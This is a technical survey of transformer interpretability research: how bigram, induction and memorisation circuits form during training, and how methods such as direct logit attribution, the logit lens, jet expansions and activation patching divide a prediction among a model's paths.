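*Context Staircase* analyzes a simplified network that sums the embeddings of all the tokens and applies a nonlinear function. If the initial weights have standard deviation $d^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma > 1/2$, statistics that involve $m$ context tokens initially have an effect of order $d^{-m\gamma}$ times that of statistics that involve none. With $d = 1{,}024$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, each extra context token makes the initial effect about 256 times smaller. This difference shrinks as the weights grow.

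Training follows this order even when the early statistics are useless. In one experiment, the network had to add two numbers from 1 to 20 and give the remainder after dividing by $M$. When $M$ divides 20, knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer. For these values of $M$, the network needed thousands of passes through the data to reach 95% accuracy, compared with typically a few hundred for other values. In a similar task, a network with fixed random embeddings learned faster at first than one with trainable embeddings, because the early gradient had pushed the trainable embeddings in nearly the same direction, which made the numbers hard to tell apart.

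### Testing the split on a language model

The same paper follows a model with 0.7 billion parameters as it trains on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, code and mathematics. For each pair of the 200 most frequent tokens, it compares the similarity of their embeddings with the similarity of the distributions of tokens that follow them. The correlation between the two rises quickly from almost zero, peaks near the start of training, and then falls to a stable level above zero.

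The early peak is good evidence that embeddings first come to encode which tokens follow them, but it doesn't show which path uses this information, since both the direct and MLP parts of the gradient contain it. The test also covers only very common tokens, so it doesn't show how quickly the embedding of a name like "Barack" would go through the same stages.

The evidence for the next stage is weaker. The paper also tries to predict the similarities between embeddings from a richer statistic, which records what followed a token and which other tokens had occurred earlier. A probe fitted on some of the tokens predicts the similarities among the rest with low error for most of training. However, if the probe gives every earlier token the same weight, it nearly recovers the plain next-token frequencies. The result would be more convincing if the paper compared this error with that of a probe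 that used those frequencies alone.

### Early weights as products of corpus statistics

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculate what the weights themselves should look like early in training. They keep only the leading term of each gradient, the one that dominates while the weights are close to zero. Their attention-only model has one coordinate in the residual stream for every word in the vocabulary, so a single matrix $T$ is the whole direct-path table. After $s$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the weights are approximately

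$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct-path table: } \quad & T \approx s\eta\, B \\
\text{OV matrix: } \quad & W_{OV} \approx \tbinom{s}{2}\eta^2\, B^\top \Phi \\
\text{QK matrix: } \quad & W_{QK} \approx \Big(3\tbinom{s}{4} + 2\tbinom{s}{3}\Big)\eta^4\, Q .
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrix $B$ holds the bigram statistics. Its entry for $b$ after $a$ is $p(a)\,(p(b \mid a) - 1/|V|)$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. This is the weight on $u_b$ in the direct part of the embedding gradient while the model still gives every word the same probability, so the two analyses give the same result for what the direct path learns first.

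$\Phi$ holds context statistics. Its entry for "fish" and "pond" measures how often "pond" has occurred earlier when "fish" is the next token. $Q$ combines both kinds of statistic so that the current token attends to earlier tokens that help predict the next one.

With $\eta = 0.005$, the coefficients after five steps are 0.025 for the direct-path table, 0.00025 for the OV matrix and about 0.00000002 for the QK matrix. So the model first learns which words follow which, then how attending to a word should change its predictions, and finally which words to attend to.

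In this model, the attention paths build on the early bigram table from the start. The OV matrix contains $B$ because the gradient reaches a head through the direct-path table, which has just learned the bigram statistics. Attending to an earlier word therefore changes the logits through the product $B B^\top \Phi$. The factor $B B^\top$ links words that tend to follow the same words, such as "they" and "she". An earlier "pond" raises the logits of "fish" and of words that could replace it.

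Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. The theorem guarantees the approximation for only about five steps at the learning rate they used, but the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times as high, the similarity stayed above 0.7 while the loss fell from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35.

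They then looked for the same patterns in Pythia 1.4B, which also has MLPs. Over the first 512 training steps, the relations between tokens at first matched the formulas closely in nearly every layer, then drifted away from them, starting in the earlier layers. In the first layer, the token representations matched the predicted pattern much better with the MLP's output than without it. This fits the importance of the first MLP in Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks.

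In the theorem, all layers have the same weights, so it applies only to the period of training before layers develop different functions, which an induction head requires.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, followed training much further on synthetic data. They generated $K$ random ten-state Markov chains and kept them fixed. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, so a bigram table describes each chain completely. Each training text came from one of these chains, with no label to identify the chain.

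If there were only one chain, the direct path could do the whole task. With many chains, it can hold only an average of their tables, which is close to uniform, so the model has to use the text. It can count what has happened in the text so far, which also works for new chains, or it can work out which training chain produced the text and use a stored copy of that chain's table. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states.

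A two-layer transformer used all four combinations at different times. Gibson and colleagues identified them by comparing its predictions with those of four ideal predictors. To trace each circuit, they took one connection between components at a time, replaced the vector it carried with an average, and measured how much the predictions changed.

| Phase | Prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from single states | How often each state has occurred in the text | The first attention layer averages over the text, and the first MLP turns the average into logits |
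| Memorising, using single states | The stored table of the chain that best fits those frequencies | The first attention layer averages over the text, and the two MLPs combine the average with the current state |
| Generalising from pairs | How often each state has followed the current one in the text | The first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the second finds the states that followed earlier copies of the current one |
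| Memorising, using pairs | The stored table of the chain that best fits the pairs | The first attention layer attends to the previous state, the first MLP encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP retrieves the table |

The circuit for generalising from pairs is an induction head that averages over all its matches. In the trained model, its queries, keys and values pass mainly through the first MLP, although induction doesn't require this.

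Memorising from pairs does require MLPs. If $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, this circuit computes

$$
\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n) ,
$$

where $\lambda$ encodes a pair, $\psi$ retrieves the probabilities $\hat\pi_n$ of the next state, and $\varphi_n$ is a summary of the text known as a task vector. If $\lambda$ were only a sum of a vector for each state, the average would depend on how often each state occurred and would lose the information about pairs. The first MLP has to make the encoding nonlinear.

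The best evidence for this circuit comes from swapping task vectors. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from a text generated by chain A with one from a text generated by chain B, the model continued the first text using chain B's table. So the task vector determines which stored table the model applies to the current state.

This averaging circuit can also generalise to new chains if the model was trained on enough chains and the task vector has enough dimensions to hold all 100 pair frequencies. So a model can predict from pairs in the context without having an induction head. In the main experiments, however, the residual stream had only 64 dimensions, and the circuit that generalised from pairs was an induction head.

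### Why the induction circuit forms late and suddenly

The model soon learned to predict from single-state frequencies. With enough training chains, it then stayed at that level for a long time before the loss dropped abruptly and the induction circuit appeared.

In this circuit, the first layer's record of the previous state is useless until the second layer matches against it, and matching achieves little until that record is clear. Gibson and colleagues studied this mutual dependence in a simplified transformer whose output is a weighted mixture of the four paths through two attention layers. In this model, the direct path can only predict that the current state will repeat, so training quickly reduces its weight to zero. While attention is still spread evenly, the other three paths all predict the state frequencies.

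Two numbers then determine when the model leaves this plateau. The strength of attention to the previous state in the first layer is $\delta$, and the strength of matching in the second is $\beta$. A simple calculation suggests that only their product affects the loss at first. In that case, the gradient would be zero when both are zero, and nothing would favour making both positive over making both negative. A more careful calculation finds small pushes towards positive values:

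$$
\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\, H_N}{3N} , \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N} .
$$

Here $N$ is the length of the text, $H_N$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains.

The push on $\delta$ arises because a chain is slightly more likely than usual to return to the state it was in just before the current one. Attending to the previous state in the first layer therefore helps slightly, for a reason unrelated to induction. With ten states, $F_1$ is about 0.08.

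The gradient on $\beta$ comes from the first layer's uniform average. At the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current state, the average includes that occurrence, so it slightly over-represents the current state. The second layer can start to match on this weak signal before training the first layer improves it.

Both numbers therefore grow steadily during the plateau, even though the loss hardly changes. When they are large enough, the softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in attention, and the loss falls suddenly. The theory predicts that the plateau's length is proportional to $N/H_N$ when the model predicts only the last state of each text. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens should make the plateau about 3.3 times as long.

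Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP. They also removed the push on $\delta$ by randomly changing the second-to-last state. As the theory predicts, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. They caution that the theory doesn't capture more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings, so we can't use it to predict how long a real language model should take.

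Muşat and colleagues reached a similar explanation for their item-label task, in which three numbers describe the induction circuit. If all three start at zero, they pass one half in a fixed order:

1. Copying what the second head retrieves to the output comes first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs $N$. Even an untrained head retrieves an average that includes the right label.
2. Matching the query with the item moved to each label comes next, after a time proportional to $N^2$. The first head's average contains only a weak trace of the item, and the second head's average contains only a weak trace of the label.
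3. Attention from each label to its own item comes last. It also takes a time proportional to $N^2$, but it develops quickly once the other two are in place.

The whole process therefore takes about four times as long when the number of pairs doubles. The wait probably grows faster than in the Markov task because each item occurs only once before the query, whereas each of the Markov task's ten states recurs many times and adds to the signal. In both theories, the second layer's matching develops ahead of the first layer's attention to the previous token, even though it comes later in the computation.

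### Competition between circuits

Whether the Markov model forms an induction head at all depends on the number of training chains:

| Number of chains | What happens after the model learns single-state frequencies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains, identifying them first from single states and gradually from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It abruptly forms an induction head, then later memorises the chains |
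| Above about 7,000 | It abruptly forms an induction head and keeps using it |

The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer with more chains. The lower threshold therefore depends on which of the two develops faster. Suppose the prediction is a mixture $\vartheta \hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\hat\pi_b$ of two circuits. Training increases the share of whichever circuit gives the right next state a higher probability, and a circuit with a larger share also gets a larger gradient. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit the model ends up using, even if the other would eventually have been better.

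With 94 chains, 64 training runs differed only in their random seeds, yet some formed an induction head quickly and others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues also slowed the growth of previous-state attention, which roughly doubled the threshold. When they instead made memorising easier by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. The experiment that slowed attention is especially good evidence for a race between the two processes because it left the model's architecture unchanged.

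The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. Below it, the model can eventually store the chains and reach a lower training loss than it could with an induction head, but it then predicts new chains less accurately. The estimate of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how long this takes, and a second method gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing a layer from the final MLP reduced the threshold tenfold, so the main difficulty seems to be retrieving the tables rather than recognising the chains.

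Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend this kind of analysis to a wider range of synthetic tasks, including chains of lookups. They prove that weights that start within a certain small family stay in it throughout training, so a few numbers can describe the whole process. Within this family, the statistics of the data determine whether training favors using the context or storing associations in the weights. When several circuits could use the context, the initial weights determine which one develops. The experiments suggest that weights starting outside the family move into it, but the proof doesn't show this.

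### From synthetic tasks to language

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues traced most of a language model's ability to learn from its context to induction heads, and reported that these heads form as the training loss drops sharply. The theories of delay were attempts to explain this observation, but they rely on synthetic tasks designed to make induction useful and leave few other patterns to learn. English text has many patterns, and the loss also falls for other reasons while induction heads are forming.

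Later work on natural language supports the broader order. Pythia 1.4B's early weights reflect bigram and context statistics, and Chang and Bergen found that the full Pythia 1B model's predictions were closest to bigram frequencies before step 2,000. Dahiya and Blondin found that early Pythia models still ranked the repeated name above the other one in sentences where the fully trained models did the reverse. Neither these studies nor the 36-billion-token run measured when induction heads form, so they can't confirm that the heads form abruptly.

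The two settings differ in what happens to the early predictions. In the Markov task, the induction head replaces the prediction from single-state frequencies, because pairs of states carry more information about the next state. The old paths still help the new circuit form. For example, the model learns to attend to the previous state mainly because of the path through the first attention layer alone, although the finished induction head doesn't use that path for its output.

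In language, the early statistics remain useful. The correlation between embeddings and next-token frequencies fell during the 36-billion-token run but didn't disappear, and bigram subnetworks persist to the end of Pythia's training. *Context Staircase* derives that statistics that use more context are added to the simpler ones without necessarily replacing them. But the direct path doesn't have to keep supplying the simpler ones, because other paths can take over part of its contribution.

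## How is a prediction divided among paths?

Because one path can take over another's contribution during training, we can't tell from a model's architecture how much each path adds to a prediction. We have to measure it in the trained model, one text at a time. The simplest method is direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP, as Ferrando and colleagues describe.

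### Direct logit attribution, step by step

1. Run the model on a text. At the last position, record the embedding and the output of every head and MLP. These vectors add up to the final residual stream.
2. Record the number $\sigma$ by which the final normalisation divides the stream.
3. Divide every recorded vector by this same $\sigma$.
4. Multiply each result by $W_U$, and compare the logits it gives to two candidate tokens.

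If $u_{\text{Smith}}$ and $u_{\text{Obama}}$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two candidates, a component with output $c$ gets the attribution

$$\frac{(u_{\text{Smith}} - u_{\text{Obama}})\cdot c}{\sigma} .$$

GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates. This step and the learned gain are linear, so we can apply them to each vector separately. The learned bias becomes one more term, and the attributions then add up exactly to the lead of "Smith" over "Obama".

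To see this in the Barack text, suppose the stream has only two coordinates and is normalised, as is common, by dividing by their root mean square. Let $u_{\text{Smith}} = (5, 1)$ and $u_{\text{Obama}} = (-5, 1)$, so that only the first coordinate distinguishes the candidates. The outputs below are invented and add up to $(1, 7)$, which has a root mean square of 5.

| Component, in order | Output | Attribution | Logit lens afterwards |
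|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Barack" | $(-4, 2)$ | −8 | −12.6 |
| First-layer head | $(-1, 0)$ | −2 | −13.1 |
| Induction head | $(6, 1)$ | 12 | 4.5 |
| Final MLP | $(0, 4)$ | 0 | 2.0 |

The direct path favours "Obama" by 8 logits, and the induction head favours "Smith" by 12. The four attributions add up to 2 logits in favour of "Smith", which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as "Obama".

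### Reading the accumulated stream

The last column comes from the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens takes the whole residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the stream. Direct logit attribution isolates one head or layer, while the lens gives an aggregate view (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

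Subtracting one lens reading from the next doesn't give the attribution of the component in between. In the example, the induction head moves the reading by 17.6 logits, but its attribution is 12. They differ because the lens divides by the stream's root mean square at that point, 2.2, while attribution uses the final value of 5 throughout. The final MLP has an attribution of zero because it writes only to the coordinate that the candidates share. It still lowers the lens reading from 4.5 to 2.0, because it raises the stream's root mean square and normalisation then shrinks everything else.

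The logit lens also assumes that each layer stores information in directions that $W_U$ can read. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), only the last layers have to do so. The paper cites evidence that the lens favours some tokens and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A poor reading therefore doesn't show that a layer lacks the information. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the lens more narrowly, to measure how close the stream is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, regardless of what later layers might do with it.

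The Jacobian lens, a newer method, estimates what later layers will do. *MicroLens* (2026) explains that it multiplies the stream at a given layer by a matrix, estimated once on web text, that represents the average effect of a small change there on the final stream. The logit lens is the special case where this matrix is the identity. It follows only the path that skips all the remaining layers, and the Jacobian lens adds an average, linear estimate of the paths through them.

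### What the embedding's term leaves out

In the example, the embedding of "Barack" has an attribution of −8. But the induction head computes its query from the same embedding, so the head's contribution of 12 also depends on "Barack". Every head and MLP at the last position receives the embedding through the residual stream. The embedding's attribution therefore measures only the direct path, not the current token's overall importance.

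Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested how often the direct path is enough alone. He trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and chose 150 predictions that it made with a probability of at least 0.3. At the position of each prediction, he set the output of every head and MLP to zero, so that only the embedding reached the unembedding matrix. The most likely token stayed the same in 12% of cases. This figure doesn't measure the direct path's share of a typical prediction, because in the other 88% of cases the path may still have raised the original token's score, but not enough to put it first.

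This model has tied embeddings, so the direct path greatly raises the current token's own logit. Oskin found that the stream's alignment with the current token started at 0.45 and disappeared within one layer. He concludes that the first two layers erase the token from the directions that the unembedding uses and store it in others. If so, negative attributions from early layers should nearly cancel the embedding's large attribution for repeating the current token, and we would have to add these terms together to learn much about the prediction.

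### A head whose output later heads erase

Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components may free up space in the residual stream by erasing what earlier ones wrote, which they called memory management. Space is limited because the stream has far fewer dimensions than all the heads and neurons that write to it combined.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with 512 dimensions. To track how much of a head's output $b$ remains in a later stream $a$, they used the ratio

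$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} ,$$

which is 1 if the stream still holds the full output and 0 if nothing remains in that direction. For a first-layer head called L0H2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of the output.

These heads wrote the opposite of L0H2's output in response to that output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the six heads' values, 91% of that output remained in the stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in a normal run. This is value composition that cancels an earlier output instead of passing it on.

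Direct logit attribution counts the writing and the erasing as separate contributions. For the model's two most likely tokens on ordinary text, the attributions of L0H2 and its erasers correlated at −0.70. On average, the erasers removed about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to add.

The team then looked for prompts where this would mislead a researcher. L0H2's output lines up with the unembedding vectors of "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore, so they wrote a prompt for each token that made that token the natural continuation. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model put "bottom" 1.07 logits ahead of "top", and L0H2 received substantial credit. However, L0H2 received about the same credit when its input came from unrelated text. The other heads with high attributions lost them under the same test, as expected if they use the prompt.

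The arithmetic in this case is correct. L0H2 does raise the score of "bottom", but in every text, and later heads remove most of the effect. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different right answers, because a head that raises the same token's score every time then helps on some prompts and hurts on others. They studied one head in one small model and chose the tokens to expose the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how common such errors are.

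### Thousands of terms that cancel

In larger models, opposing contributions are everywhere. Oskin split the logit of the predicted token into one term for each MLP neuron and one for each of the 64 channels in each attention head, leaving out the embeddings. Across 18 models, the terms that lowered this logit added up to a median of seven times the net total. In his main model they added up to twenty times the net total, and the number of components behind a prediction depended heavily on how he counted:

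| Total to be explained | Components needed for 90% of it |
|---|---|
| Net sum of all terms | 53 |
| Sum of the positive terms | 11,974 |
| Sum of the sizes of all terms | 23,971 |

The model has 46,080 such components. Oskin prefers the first count because he thinks most of the opposing terms come from the layers reorganising the stream in the same way for every prediction. A fixed linear map of a layer's input accounts for about 74% of what a typical layer writes, which supports his view.

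However, the count is small partly because of the arithmetic. If the negative terms are twenty times the net, the positive terms must be 21 times the net, so the 53 components supply only about 4% of the positive total. We can treat them as the explanation only if the remaining terms would cancel anyway. The attributions also don't predict the effect of removing a component well. When Oskin removed the largest contributors, the logit fell by only 42–50% of the predicted amount, because the remaining components changed their outputs.

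Attention's apparent share of the prediction also depends on the size of the pieces counted. Counting whole heads instead of channels raises it from 27% to 45%, so attention has no single share, even for the same model and texts.

Comparing two candidates removes whatever pushes both equally. In each of six models, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. The difference had to come from earlier context, through attention. At the position where a token lost, the components that pushed hardest for it still gave it 48–73% of the push they gave it where it won. Its net push stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs. The winner led by a median of three to five logits, depending on the model, mainly because the components supporting it contributed more.

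He also looked for components that specifically suppressed the losing token and found none. This need not conflict with McDougall and colleagues' finding that a head in GPT-2 small suppresses copying, because that head acts on words that already occur in the text, and the losing tokens in these pairs may not occur there.

### What normalisation does to the split

Attribution gives each component a separate term only because we record $\sigma$ and hold it fixed. When the model runs, every component helps determine $\sigma$, so removing one rescales the contributions of all the others. The normalisation steps before each layer create similar dependencies.

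Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared a component's attribution with its direct effect. They measured the direct effect by subtracting the component's output from the final stream, keeping all other outputs fixed, then normalising again and calculating the change in the logits. In the numerical example, the induction head has a direct effect of 11.1, compared with an attribution of 12, and the final MLP has a direct effect of −2.5, compared with an attribution of 0. The four direct effects add up to −1.3 rather than the actual lead of 2, so they don't divide up the prediction. Attributions do divide it up, by ignoring each component's influence on $\sigma$.

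For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two measures was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). This figure may overstate the problem for a comparison of two candidates, because the team measured only the correct token's logit, and Oskin points out that removing components shrinks the stream, which makes all the logits rise together. On GPT-2, this can reverse the sign of the apparent effect.

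Baroni and colleagues also made versions of GPT-2 without this problem. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adjust. In the finished models, attribution and direct effect are mathematically the same, and the gap was zero.

The change made predictions only slightly worse on most text. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's at each size. But on the unfiltered collection, the largest model's average loss rose to 130 because of extreme errors on a few texts.

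The models without normalisation were also overconfident. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP affect all the logits about equally, and researchers think they control how confident the model is. Baroni and colleagues fixed the activations of three such neurons at their averages, which raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. This is good evidence that the neurons work through $\sigma$, as the final MLP does in the numerical example. Direct logit attribution assigns only a small contribution to such a component, even if the model's probabilities depend on it.

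Normalisation also changes the direct path's contribution, because it divides the fixed column for "Barack" by a $\sigma$ that depends on the whole context. The direct path can therefore add 8 logits to "Obama" in one text and 5 in another. In the altered GPT-2 models the direct path is a fixed table again, but further training has changed their weights, so the results may not hold exactly for the original models.

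### Expanding the nonlinear parts

Direct logit attribution treats an MLP's output as one term, even if it depends on both the current token and the context. The weighted Taylor series of Chen and colleagues, which they call jet expansions, split such terms further. For a layer $f$ that receives the sum of several vectors $x_i$, the general form is

$$f\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, J^k f(x_i) + \text{remainder}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

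Here $J^k f(x_i)$ is the Taylor series of $f$ around $x_i$, cut off at order $k$ and evaluated at the full sum. At order zero it is $f(x_i)$, the layer's output when its input is $x_i$ alone. Expanding every layer in turn gives $2^L$ paths, as in a linear model. A last expansion splits the final normalisation.

A single neuron shows why the remainder need not vanish. Suppose that the neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. The embedding supplies −1 and attention supplies 3, so the input is 2 and the output is 2. The series around −1 gives zero at every order, because the function is flat there. The series around 3 gives 2 from the first order on. With equal weights the expansion gives 1, and the remainder stays at 1 however many orders we add. (The theory assumes smooth functions, but low-order expansions of a smooth curve close to this one behave in nearly the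 same way.)

Putting all the weight on the second series removes the remainder, but it also assigns the neuron's whole output to the attention path, even though the embedding reduced that output from 3 to 2. So a small remainder doesn't prove that an expansion has divided the credit correctly.

At order zero, the direct path's term is $w\,W_U\,\text{norm}(W_E x_n)$, which normalises the embedding by its own size. In the numerical example, this term is $-12.6\,w$, whereas direct logit attribution gives −8. The logit lens is the simplest expansion of this kind. It is of order zero and has a single centre, which is the stream after the chosen layer.

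Chen and colleagues compared the expanded logits of several GPT models with the original ones on 100 sentences. They tested expansions with one term for each layer and expansions around the stream at a single layer. The average cosine similarities were high, often close to 1, though they varied with the model and its size. In one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the expanded and original logits had the same most likely token at every position.

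These results show that such expansions can reproduce a model's output, but they are weaker evidence about individual paths. The weights in the GPT-Neo example were tuned to reduce the remainder. Cosine similarity can also be high because both sets of logits share a large constant, which has no effect on probabilities. The test also didn't cover all $2^L$ paths.

### Reading n-grams from the weights

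The order-zero terms of bigram paths depend only on the current token, so Chen and colleagues could compute them for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. They ranked the bigrams given by the direct path and the paths through one MLP. When they included one attention layer, they got patterns of three tokens, such as "for", "use" and "purposes".

They followed these bigrams through 555,000 steps of OLMo-7B's training. The top ten began as nonsense, such as "ICUirling", and settled on sensible pairs after about 200,000 steps. The top thousand kept approaching their final form long after the loss had almost stopped falling. Some pairs, including "at least", rose early and later fell, while "make sure" was still rising at the end. The team suggests that "at least" fell because the model had learned more of the words that can follow "at". The pair could also have fallen because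 paths outside the analysis took over part of the prediction.

The same method can compare two versions of a model. Llama-2-7B scores 21.25 on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, and its chat version scores 0. Yet the total probability of toxic bigrams barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat version has kept its toxic knowledge. That fits the finding that the strongest provocations made both versions produce toxic text at similar rates (88% and 84%). But bigram paths exclude context, so this comparison couldn't detect a change that makes the chat version avoid toxic words in particular contexts.

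Finding an n-gram in the weights also doesn't show that the model relies on it. When the team disabled the first-layer heads of OLMo-7B that it had linked to certain patterns, the relevant logits always fell, but very little. The largest drop was 0.157, for a head linked to mathematical text, and the drop for a head linked to "into account" was 0.0001. The team suggests that other components may supply the same patterns, and notes that it examined only some of each head's paths.

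### Splitting the effect of a small edit

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, avoids the choice of weights by dividing up a smaller quantity. Instead of a whole logit, the method splits the effect of a slight change to the model's activations at an inner layer. For a slight enough change, attention and an MLP each act like a matrix, their derivative at the current activations. If these matrices are $A$ and $M$, one layer multiplies the change by

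$$(I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA .$$

The four terms are the bypass path, the attention-only path, the MLP-only path and the mixed path. Several layers produce many more terms, but each one still belongs to one of these four groups. Their contributions $t_1, \dots, t_4$ to the difference between two candidates' logits add up to the total first-order effect. To measure cancellation, Shu uses the ratio

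$$R = \frac{(t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4)^2}{t_1^2 + t_2^2 + t_3^2 + t_4^2} .$$

$R$ is below 1 when the contributions mostly oppose each other and above 1 when they mostly reinforce each other. For example, contributions of 3, −2, 1 and −1 give $R = 1/15$, or about 0.07.

Shu applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts that give attributes such as colours to two named people. The edit changed the output of a middle attention layer along a direction linked to whether the two people shared an attribute. Over 256 pairs of names, the four groups of paths partly cancelled in both models. The attention-only path tended to oppose the mixed path. The MLP-only path tended to oppose the bypass path, so the MLPs were partly undoing what the residual stream would have carried straight to the output.

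Little of this cancellation was specific to the attributes. $R$ was only 0.02 lower for meaningful edits than for random edits of the same size in Qwen, which is within the range of chance, and 0.07 lower in Llama. When Shu used a second set of names and divided the last MLP into two groups of neurons, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.05 to 0.17 in Llama. The total effect of each edit was unchanged, so the four broad groups had masked opposition between neurons. The paths also cancelled strongly in one vision transformer, but they reinforced each other slightly in another.

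Like the direct path, the bypass path skips the layers between its start and end. But it starts in the middle of the model, where the stream already contains information that attention has moved. Its contribution therefore doesn't measure how much the current token's embedding adds directly to the logits.

A local linear approximation measures how sensitive the output is to each path, which can differ greatly from how much the path contributes. Suppose a head adds $6w$ to the logit of "Smith", where $w$ is its attention weight on that word. The slope of $6w$ with respect to the word's attention score is $6w(1-w)$. When $w$ is 0.999, the head adds almost 6 logits, but the slope is only about 0.006. Judged by the effect of small changes to the score, the head would seem to hardly matter, even if it accounts for the entire lead "Smith" has over other words.

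The approximation is also specific to one text. When Shu made the same edit in Qwen with two phrasings of the prompt, the edit's average effect on the choice between "red" and "blue" changed from 0.0065 to −0.0018 logits. The phrasings also differed in length and in the position of the query, so wording alone may not explain the reversal.

Larger changes are harder to predict from slopes. Baroni and colleagues used slopes to estimate the effect of replacing the residual stream at one position with its value from another prompt. The estimates were no more accurate in the models without normalisation, so the errors probably come mainly from the attention softmax and the MLPs.

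## How do experiments test what each path does?

A path's contribution to a logit is one term in a sum. Its causal effect is the change in the model's output when we alter that path. The two can differ because the alteration may also change the outputs of other components. Suppose an induction head adds 6 to the logit of "Smith" and we delete that head. If a later head suppresses copying, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small, it will now lower the logit of "Smith" by less, so the logit falls by less than 6 overall.

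*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) divides the total effect of changing a component into a direct and an indirect effect. Baroni and colleagues measured the direct effect by holding every other component's output fixed. The indirect effect is the rest, and direct logit attribution doesn't measure it.

### Necessary and sufficient components

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when we replace the component's output and let the rest of the model run. Chang and Bergen tested necessity by removing bigram subnetworks. A set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when we replace the outputs of all the other components.

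Suppose the direct path puts "Obama" 4 logits ahead of "Smith", and two heads both copy "Smith". If we keep the direct path in place throughout, the result depends on how much each head adds:

| Each head adds | Lead of "Smith" with both heads | With one head | Each head is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −1 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | Sufficient but not necessary |

Removing one head at a time would miss both heads in the second row. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two other experiments. Noising copies activations from a run on a changed text into a run on the original text to see which of them break the behaviour, and would find the heads in the first row. Denoising copies activations from the original run into the changed one to see which of them restore the behaviour, and would find the heads in the second row.

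### Adding paths by length

We can remove a head by deleting its output, but a single path is harder to remove because a head's output mixes many paths. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a given length from an attention-only model:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream. All heads now read only the embeddings, and only the direct path reaches the logits.
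3. Run it with the saved patterns again, this time adding the outputs saved in step 2 to the stream. Save the heads' new outputs. The logits now include the direct path and every path through one head.
4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The second-layer heads computed these from a stream that contained first-layer outputs, so paths through two heads now reach the logits too.

In a two-layer model, step 4 restores the full model. The drop in loss from each step to the next measures what the new paths add. Elhage and colleagues used this method and found that virtual attention heads, the paths through two heads, added little. Among the paths through one head, those through second-layer heads mattered more than those through first-layer heads.

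The method credits shorter paths with any prediction that longer paths could also make. If the direct path and a head both make "Obama" more likely after "Barack", the direct path lowers the loss first, so the head appears to add less than it would alone.

Saving the attention patterns also hides query and key composition. In step 2, the stream at "Smith" lacks the previous-token head's record of "Barack", but the saved pattern still makes the induction head attend to "Smith". The method therefore attributes a prediction that needs both heads to the induction head alone. So the greater importance of second-layer heads doesn't show that the model could do without the first layer.

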